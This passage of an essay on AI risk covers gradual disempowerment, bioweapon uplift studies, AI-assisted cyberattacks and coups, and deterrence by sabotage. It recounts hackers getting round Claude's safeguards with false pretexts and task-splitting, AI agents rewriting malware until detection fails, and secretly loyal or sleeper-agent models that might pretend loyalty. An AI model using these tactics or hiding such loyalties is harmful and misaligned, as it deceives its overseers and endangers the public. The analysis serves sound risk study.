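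Bargaining power also shifts from workers to firms. If a tenth of workers stopped work for a year, the government would once have lost 6 per cent of its revenue in wage tax, but now it would lose 1 per cent. If five equally large firms earned all the profits, the departure of one would cost the government 18 per cent, so a finance minister would have good reason to put that firm's requests ahead of the workers'.

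Ministers who want to win elections would still have a reason to fund the health programme, and many of them presumably care whether people are ill. In the example, only one of the reasons to govern well gets weaker, which matters most where the other reasons are already weak.

Countries that live largely on oil or similar income, which political scientists call "rentier states", offer a real comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly overstated for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. The Gulf states are better evidence for the milder version, in which people live comfortably but have little political power. Norway, however, was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also still taxes its workers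 heavily. The order of events seems to matter, and *Position* makes a related point when it urges governments to pass an AI tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

### What AI already does, and who decides

The clearest measurements come from the AI companies. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September 2026 and was speeding up development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). OpenAI reported that its agents do 3.1 days of work for every human day, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). Taken literally, this ratio means that agents do about three-quarters of the combined work, though the share depends heavily on how OpenAI converts an agent's output into days.

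AI also gives a great deal of advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate is low, but many people use these systems every day, and the study links its findings to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete everyone else while producing work that departs from what the people value, more of the economy will run on such work.

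Figures for administration are harder to find. Kulveit and colleagues mention software that drafts contracts, analyses legal documents and helps with hiring, but these examples don't show how much of a government's or company's paperwork AI handles.

All these figures describe tasks, so they don't show that anyone has given up control, which is the power to decide what the task is, reject the result or stop the work. Claude can write nearly all of Anthropic's code while people at Anthropic still decide what to build and release.

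People who delegate enough work to AI can lose practical control over decisions even if they keep the legal authority to make them. For example, an official who must approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The official can legally refuse any of them but will rarely know enough to do so. AI companies face a similar problem. On the day OpenAI published its 3.1 figure, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that one of its main safety tools, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

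### The dispute of November 2026

Many people who build AI expect that as AI takes over work, it will also gain authority. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture that he published on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people in the industry share the expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despises it. In *Handing over humanity*, a developer at a large AI company told Teslo (2026) that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

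The argument became public on 25 November, a week after Ball's essay. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, much as supporters of self-driving cars do, that if AI demonstrably makes better decisions and saves lives, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

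Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had told the New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. In a 2024 essay, he had suggested that AI systems in a future economy might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

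Rival executives had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had called a handover a "terrible idea" and warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*.

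Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even where a more centralised authority would be more efficient. He said that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours letting AI complete whole tasks in many cases, but would slow or stop this where it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough supervision. Axios stood by its report.

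He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Within days, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

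Amodei's distinction is reasonable and close to the difference between a task and authority. It works well for a car, whose passenger still chooses the destination, but less well for distributing an economy's income, a task that amounts to governing. Neither the distinction nor Wang and Altman's opposition to a handover addresses the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that enough delegated tasks add up to lost authority, without anyone deciding to surrender it. Amodei, Wang and Altman all run organisations that sell this automation.

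### Can people keep control, or take it back?

One objection is that AI systems have no legal power. Shareholders own the companies, voters choose the government, and courts can overrule both. A board that puts an AI system in charge of a factory can remove the system, just as it could dismiss a manager.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that people could keep their votes and formal authority while real power moved elsewhere. Human deliberation looks slow, so institutions delegate more. People then get less practice at making decisions and become less able to challenge the ones AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still cast the votes but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Ownership may not be enough to keep control either. England's landed aristocracy began the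 industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Even if today's owners kept control, most people might still lose it to other people rather than to AI.

These replies show that legal control can become hollow, but not that it must. A parliament doesn't need to understand how a chemical works to ban it, and a court can order a company to stop doing something without being able to do it better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even AGI would bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy". The standard for permanent loss of control should be high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

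People's ability to restore human control depends partly on whether they still know how to do the work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the word "enfeeblement" for the loss of know-how from delegating more and more important functions to machines. A city could probably take back the issuing of parking permits within weeks, but it would struggle to take back a power grid that only AI had operated for twenty years, because the engineers would have retired and nobody would have trained replacements. The competition that drove the delegation would also make it harder to reverse.

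*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios like this include only the feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict and organised resistance. Castro cites some early evidence of such resistance, a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Ball adds that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. He concludes that they overestimated how quickly AI would displace people.

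This is a serious problem for anyone who treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mostly to explain why it might fail. But opposing a data centre is much easier than running a hospital without the software it has come to depend on. Slow adoption may also explain Ball's observation, in which case the effects could still arrive later. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

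If AI systems do what people want, a government could also have them explain its laws, train its staff and plan a return to human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects aligned superintelligence to solve some problems of this kind, but warns that other problems will come first and that some solutions are possible only before superintelligence arrives. It compares very rapid progress to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a legislature might lose powers without noticing until it tried to use them.

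## The view that AI is most dangerous as a weapon in human hands

Even if people kept full authority over AI systems, and the systems did exactly what their users asked, some users would want to kill other people. Nielsen (2025) treats this as the central problem in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, above all by making destructive technology cheaper and easier to produce. Whether a person or the AI system itself uses that power matters less to him.

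Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, doesn't deny that AI systems might escape human control, but he thinks the focus on escape has misled people on both sides. Some find it hard to believe machines could ever take over, so they dismiss the risk of catastrophe altogether. Others believe machines could take over and go into alignment research, which does nothing about cheap weapons.

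### Why an obedient system could still be dangerous

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent system to design a fast-spreading, highly lethal virus and help release it. He doubts the usual answer, that developers will train their systems to refuse, because he thinks people won't agree on which knowledge is too dangerous to share and armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds any of it. Refusals are also easy to remove from models that anyone can download. In 2023, a group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made one such model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

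One such cult was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group founded in 1987. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with real scientific expertise. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to start one, with programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen worries that a superintelligent system could supply the competence that most such groups have lacked.

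His argument depends on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the possibility that some technology is so destructive, and so cheap and easy to make, that a few people could end civilisation with it. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but his candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards them publicly gave up the work in 2024. If recipes for ruin exist, superintelligence might quickly find some that people would have needed centuries to discover.

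Nielsen's most contentious claim is that alignment research can add to the danger. Research that makes AI systems reliable and easy to direct also makes them easier to sell, which brings superintelligence closer. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because their customers want it. But preventing people from making pathogens isn't very profitable, so that work gets far less money and prestige.

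This is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, since a system that always follows its user's wishes will also follow a murderer's. The claim that alignment research does more harm than good needs more support. It holds only if the research brings superintelligence much closer and the safeguards it produces are worth little. Nielsen doesn't estimate either. He also accepts that the vulnerable world hypothesis is unproven. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely, in which neither could prove his case.

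### One model, two purposes

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology, the usual comparison for dual use, than in AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas bombs usually need about 90 per cent. A country that wants a bomb therefore has to take extra steps, which inspectors can look for. The material is also scarce, which may be why nobody is known to have built a home-made bomb. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a very simple one was possible, and that at least two people later produced plausible designs.

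Biology is closer to AI, because the same laboratory and much of the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people have abused its Claude models, gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even so, a biological weapon requires living samples, equipment and trained people.

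A general-purpose AI model can serve both purposes without any change. A model that helps a toxicologist understand a poison can help a poisoner understand it too, and copying the model costs almost nothing. Even its developer may be unable to tell the two users apart. In one case in Anthropic's report, someone used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on the genes that help a family of viruses disable the immune system. The research could help scientists weaken such a virus, but it could also help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable the immune system. Anthropic's safeguards didn't block the work, because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

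A well-known earlier experiment did require a change to the software, though a small one. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, started with a program that designed possible medicines and penalized any it predicted would be toxic. They reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, the program produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers never made any of them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof, and as a "wake-up call" for the industry.

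Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has more than enough chemical weapons. The objection is fair because a list of thousands of possible poisons adds little for someone who can't make the known ones. A chemist would also still have to work out how to make and test each new molecule. The experiment showed how easily people can redirect a search for medicines towards poisons, but it didn't show that AI brings anyone closer to a working weapon.

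### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

To find that out, researchers have to test people as well as software. By early 2025, AI systems were beating biologists in written tests. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Sceptics often object that a determined person could already find this information with a search engine. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. In one such test, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. Odds differ from probability, so if 10 in 100 people had succeeded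 without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 in 100 succeeded with it, rather than 47.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight test sets relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. About nine in ten novices said safeguards had caused them little difficulty.

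These results largely answer the objection for work at a computer. Both groups could search the same public information, but the group with AI used that information far better. Nielsen similarly says that much of what an outstanding scientist does is put together published findings.

Sceptics' stronger objection is that making a pathogen takes physical skill. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, the main barrier for untrained people is often a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge.

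The largest test of this objection supports it, at least for the AI of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. The participants received only safety training. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

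| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

People with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and they tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the margin of error ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands.

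So few people finished that the study could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of about 19 per cent without AI, but the actual rate was below 7. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a study like theirs would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result still makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely. The study may also make the whole job look easier than it is, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project.

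*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mentions an analysis that calls the skill barrier overstated. One result from Hong and colleagues fits this view. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells by themselves, even though this requires sterile technique, which people usually learn from a mentor. This suggests that some laboratory work is easier to learn than experts thought, with or without AI.

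The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about AI's practical help. It reports that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its studies, and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much novices used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. The institute hasn't published its studies in enough detail to explain the difference.

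Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, but researchers have no equally large laboratory trial of the newer ones. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI agents matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical steps but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. In a small test described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used one of two AI models to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3, a rival model. The test was much too small to rank the models, and it compared them only with each other, so it can't show how much either helped.

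A large improvement in laboratory skill wouldn't increase the danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be only twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. Someone with the skill still has to want to cause an outbreak, get the materials, avoid the police and release something that spreads.

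People with scientific training may also be a greater concern than novices, because they need less help. Aum Shinrikyo had such people among its members. The five biology cases in Anthropic's 2026 report all involve working scientists, though Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, a service that resold access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate had dozens of life scientists among its users, some with links to military institutions. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator returned within days and then set up the service to use other companies' models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. In another case, filters on Anthropic's stronger models forced a bird flu researcher to use its weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help.

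Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this about its current ones. Neither the trials nor these cases show that anyone has made a biological weapon with AI's help.

### What hackers have already done

Hackers don't need a laboratory, and the evidence about their use of AI comes from real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best documented case, a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state.

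The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

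Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They also picked the targets and approved each major step. Claude carried out the tasks as an agent, but the campaign was a case of people using AI as a weapon, unlike the break-ins that AI agents have carried out unasked.

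Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes hackers who had automated even more of their work. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It set up AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if they could, to rewrite the software until they no longer did. Defenders could previously slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools, but this system could replace the tools almost as soon as defenders recognised them.

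Criminals gained similar abilities. In one attack that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another, hackers started with a single stolen login token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop summed up the report's findings by saying that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

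A separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 reached a similar conclusion. High-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised AI to do the work, and no longer in technical skill. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

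All these figures come from one company, Anthropic, observing its own customers. It can see what people ask Claude to do, but it often can't see the rest of an operation, and it can't count the people it failed to catch. It also chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were unusual. They show that hackers with modest skills can now run attacks that used to take a team, but not how much damage AI has added overall.

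### Military uses

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used it in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. One of the Russian teams, probably freelancers, worked on a swarm of drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They had tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

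These groups were breaking Anthropic's rules, but governments develop autonomous weapons openly. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014, but have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding. A drone that picks its own targets blurs the difference between a weapon and an agent, because its commander decides to launch it but may not know whom it will kill.

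### What decides whether attack outruns defence

Defenders can use AI too, which is Anthropic's reason for continuing to release models that hackers misuse. Which side gains more depends largely on what each attempt costs, how long repairs take and who gets the best AI first.

The cost of an attempted break-in determines who is worth attacking. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each takes $200 of skilled labour. A successful break-in then costs $20,000 on average, and criminals looking for money will ignore anyone with less than that to steal. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $5, a successful break-in costs $500, and a village dentist becomes worth attacking.

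An example with invented numbers shows how the other two factors work and how much timing matters. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with one serious flaw, which anyone with the latest AI model can find in two days. Once defenders find the flaw, they repair all 1,000 systems at a steady rate over 30 days. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, each system is open to attack for 15 days on average, for a total of 15,000 days of exposure.

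| Who gets the model first | Time to repair all systems | Total days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, by 20 days | 30 days | 35,000 |
| Both on the same day | 30 days | 15,000 |
| Both on the same day | 10 days | 5,000 |
| Defenders, by 20 days | 30 days | about 1,700 |

A 20-day head start for defenders removes almost nine-tenths of the exposure. Two-thirds of the systems are already safe when attackers find the flaw, and the rest become safe within the next ten days.

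In practice, a head start helps less than this, because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. Anthropic says opportunistic hackers race to exploit newly repaired flaws. If attackers need only a day to build an attack from the repair, the exposure in the last row rises from about 1,700 days to about 14,000. Also cutting the repair time to ten days would lower it to about 4,000. Finding flaws first therefore helps much less if hospitals and small firms take months to install the repairs.

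In the longer term, defenders may have the advantage in software. A fix usually lasts, and a company can copy it to every customer at almost no cost. If AI could find nearly all the serious flaws in a program before its release, attackers would have few left to exploit. The transition would still be dangerous, because many organisations run old software that nobody maintains.

### Why biology is different

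People can't patch their immune systems the way they patch software. The first widely used covid vaccines took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was extraordinarily fast, and getting them to most of the world took much longer. An attacker using a contagious virus also has to succeed only once, so they don't need thousands of inexpensive attempts.

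Delay also does more harm in an outbreak. In the software example, taking 40 days instead of 30 to repair every system adds a third to the exposure. If an outbreak doubles every five days, cases quadruple during a ten-day delay. Some malicious software copies itself too, but engineers can disconnect a computer and restore it from a backup.

Biological attackers have problems that hackers don't. Their experiments are slow and may infect them, and they can't safely test whether a virus spreads among people. Defenders also don't have to know which virus is coming, because good ventilation and masks work against many airborne diseases. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order.

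Nielsen considers these wider protections the best reply to his cult scenario. Even if an AI system helped design a virus, controls on laboratory equipment, checks on DNA orders and police work might stop anyone from making it, and superintelligent AI could help with all of them. He agrees that societies have handled most new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared, but he doubts whether institutions could keep up with much faster discovery. He also points out that an attack may have no equally simple defence. For example, no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear missile attack, even though nuclear weapons have existed since 1945.

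Defenders may have little time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious people being able to use it. Safeguards on the best models can lengthen this period, but other developers eventually catch up. In December 2025, the institute estimated that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That is enough time to fix most software, if organisations install the fixes promptly, but not to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, or to improve the air in most public buildings. The main defences against an engineered virus would therefore have to exist before an AI model could help someone make one.

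## The view that a few people could use AI to seize power

Some people who use AI as a weapon may want to rule a country rather than destroy it, which Amodei treats as a separate danger. He imagines his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a real country of 50 million people that appears around 2027, and lists five risks for a national security adviser to consider.

| Risk | What the adviser would ask |
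|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does this country have hostile goals of its own, and could it dominate the world? |
| Misuse for destruction | If it follows instructions, could terrorists use some of its people to do far more damage? |
| Misuse for seizing power | If a dictator or a company controls it, could they use it to dominate everyone else? |
| Economic disruption | If it trades peacefully, could it still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth? |
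| Indirect effects | Could the rapid changes it brings destabilise the world? |

Using AI to seize power is partly like using a weapon, because the AI obeys its user, and partly like an AI takeover, because it would help the user gain lasting control over other people. Amodei thinks this risk is probably much more worrying than destruction by individuals and small groups.

He is most afraid of four tools: swarms of autonomous armed drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with a government, propaganda from an AI with years of information about its target, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. After it he ranks democracies with advanced AI, then less democratic countries that host large data centres,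 and then AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, ranks the companies higher. It argues that the most likely plotters are leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

### Why coups have needed cooperation

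Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, according to Forethought. The plotters all needed people to drive the tanks and arrest the ministers, and once in power they needed officials, police and workers to run the country. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

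In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and legislators got inside and voted against the decree, which lasted about six hours.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or report it. In an invented example, a plot needs 100 officers, each with a 3 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. With only five people, it would be 86 per cent. Real officers watch each other, though, so their decisions aren't independent, and a coup can succeed because everyone believes it already has. AI could also help create that belief. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, someone who controlled it could use it to tell them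 all at once that the rest of the army supported the coup.

### How AI could replace the accomplices

Forethought's argument assumes AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. Nobody had such systems when the study appeared. The study describes three ways they could make a coup easier.

The simplest way for a few people to seize power with AI is to replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems that won't. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. Developers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In a company, managers might build an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction. It might then follow an instruction to secretly make the next AI system loyal to the chief executive,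 because doing so may not be illegal.

The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty of this kind. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI could order those AIs to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the one after. The armed forces might eventually buy robots that passed every test but still answered to someone outside the chain of command. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. But in 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and adding it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The chance of colleagues noticing shrinks as AI does more of the work of building AI.

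The third mechanism is exclusive access to the best models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a few months' head start could become an enormous lead, and executives or officials might demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the strongest systems. They could use these systems to plan a conventional coup, to hack and take over military robots, or to design and build weapons in automated factories where no worker could raise the alarm.

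The three mechanisms reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a centralised American AI project replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, then has it make all later systems secretly loyal to him. No one outside the project has AI capable enough to detect this. Once the armed forces adopt these systems, he orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Automation could also make coups harder. A general can bribe, frighten or mislead soldiers into joining a plot, but a machine that reliably refused illegal orders might never take part in one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building such machines but doubt that the rules would be easy to write. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what is legal. If every machine deferred to a committee on such questions, the committee could stage a coup. A leader might also use AI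 to write a legal argument that got the machines to comply. So the effect of automation on the risk of a coup depends heavily on who writes the instructions and whether anyone else can check them.

Competition between AI companies also reduces this risk for now. By April 2025, three companies had topped a leading test of scientific knowledge, so no single group controlled all the best models. Forethought thinks one dominant project would be much more dangerous than several, but expects rising costs, faster AI research or a government merger to reduce the number of projects.

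The study's historical argument is its strongest, because refusal by soldiers and officials has limited what rulers can do. Its claims about AI are forecasts. It also leaves open the possibility that a plotter could misjudge his own AI, which might only pretend to be loyal, help the coup succeed, and then remove the new ruler.

### Superweapons and strategic monopoly

A ruler with an obedient robot army would still face other countries, some of them with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers whether AI could overcome that limit too.

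They describe two levels of advantage that a "superweapon" might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its enemies even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps through much better drones or a cyberattack that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent nuclear retaliation, which would leave the rest of the world at its mercy. It might do this by locating every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that let nothing through.

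Superintelligence could lead to a monopoly on power by speeding up the invention of weapons in general, even if nobody can predict which weapon would be decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

They think people would probably lose control of such a process if they ran it at full speed. They also fear that governments would run it anyway, because officials might accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than lose to a rival. During the Second World War, some scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000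 times as high.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a programme would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Satellites could easily find the site, and China would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of a superintelligence.

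Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather rely on mutual vulnerability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, countries avoid seeking an AI monopoly because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The idea resembles mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each can retaliate. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position with AI.

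Sabotage could begin with spying on a rival's project. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training data so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it could use missiles. Putting data centres underground wouldn't prevent sabotage, because insiders and hackers could still get in. Construction could also take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

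For the arrangement to work, governments would have to make clear which acts would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also need inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets, so that nobody attacked a centre that only ran chatbots. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which kept both sides vulnerable. The AI powers might similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the standoff to delay superintelligence, but they don't intend it to last for decades.

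This puts them at odds with Amodei, who wants the United States and its allies to dominate powerful AI so that they can contain autocracies. The Chinese government could see that as a bid for a strategic monopoly.

### What a race could cost

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a contest between the United States and China would bring three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

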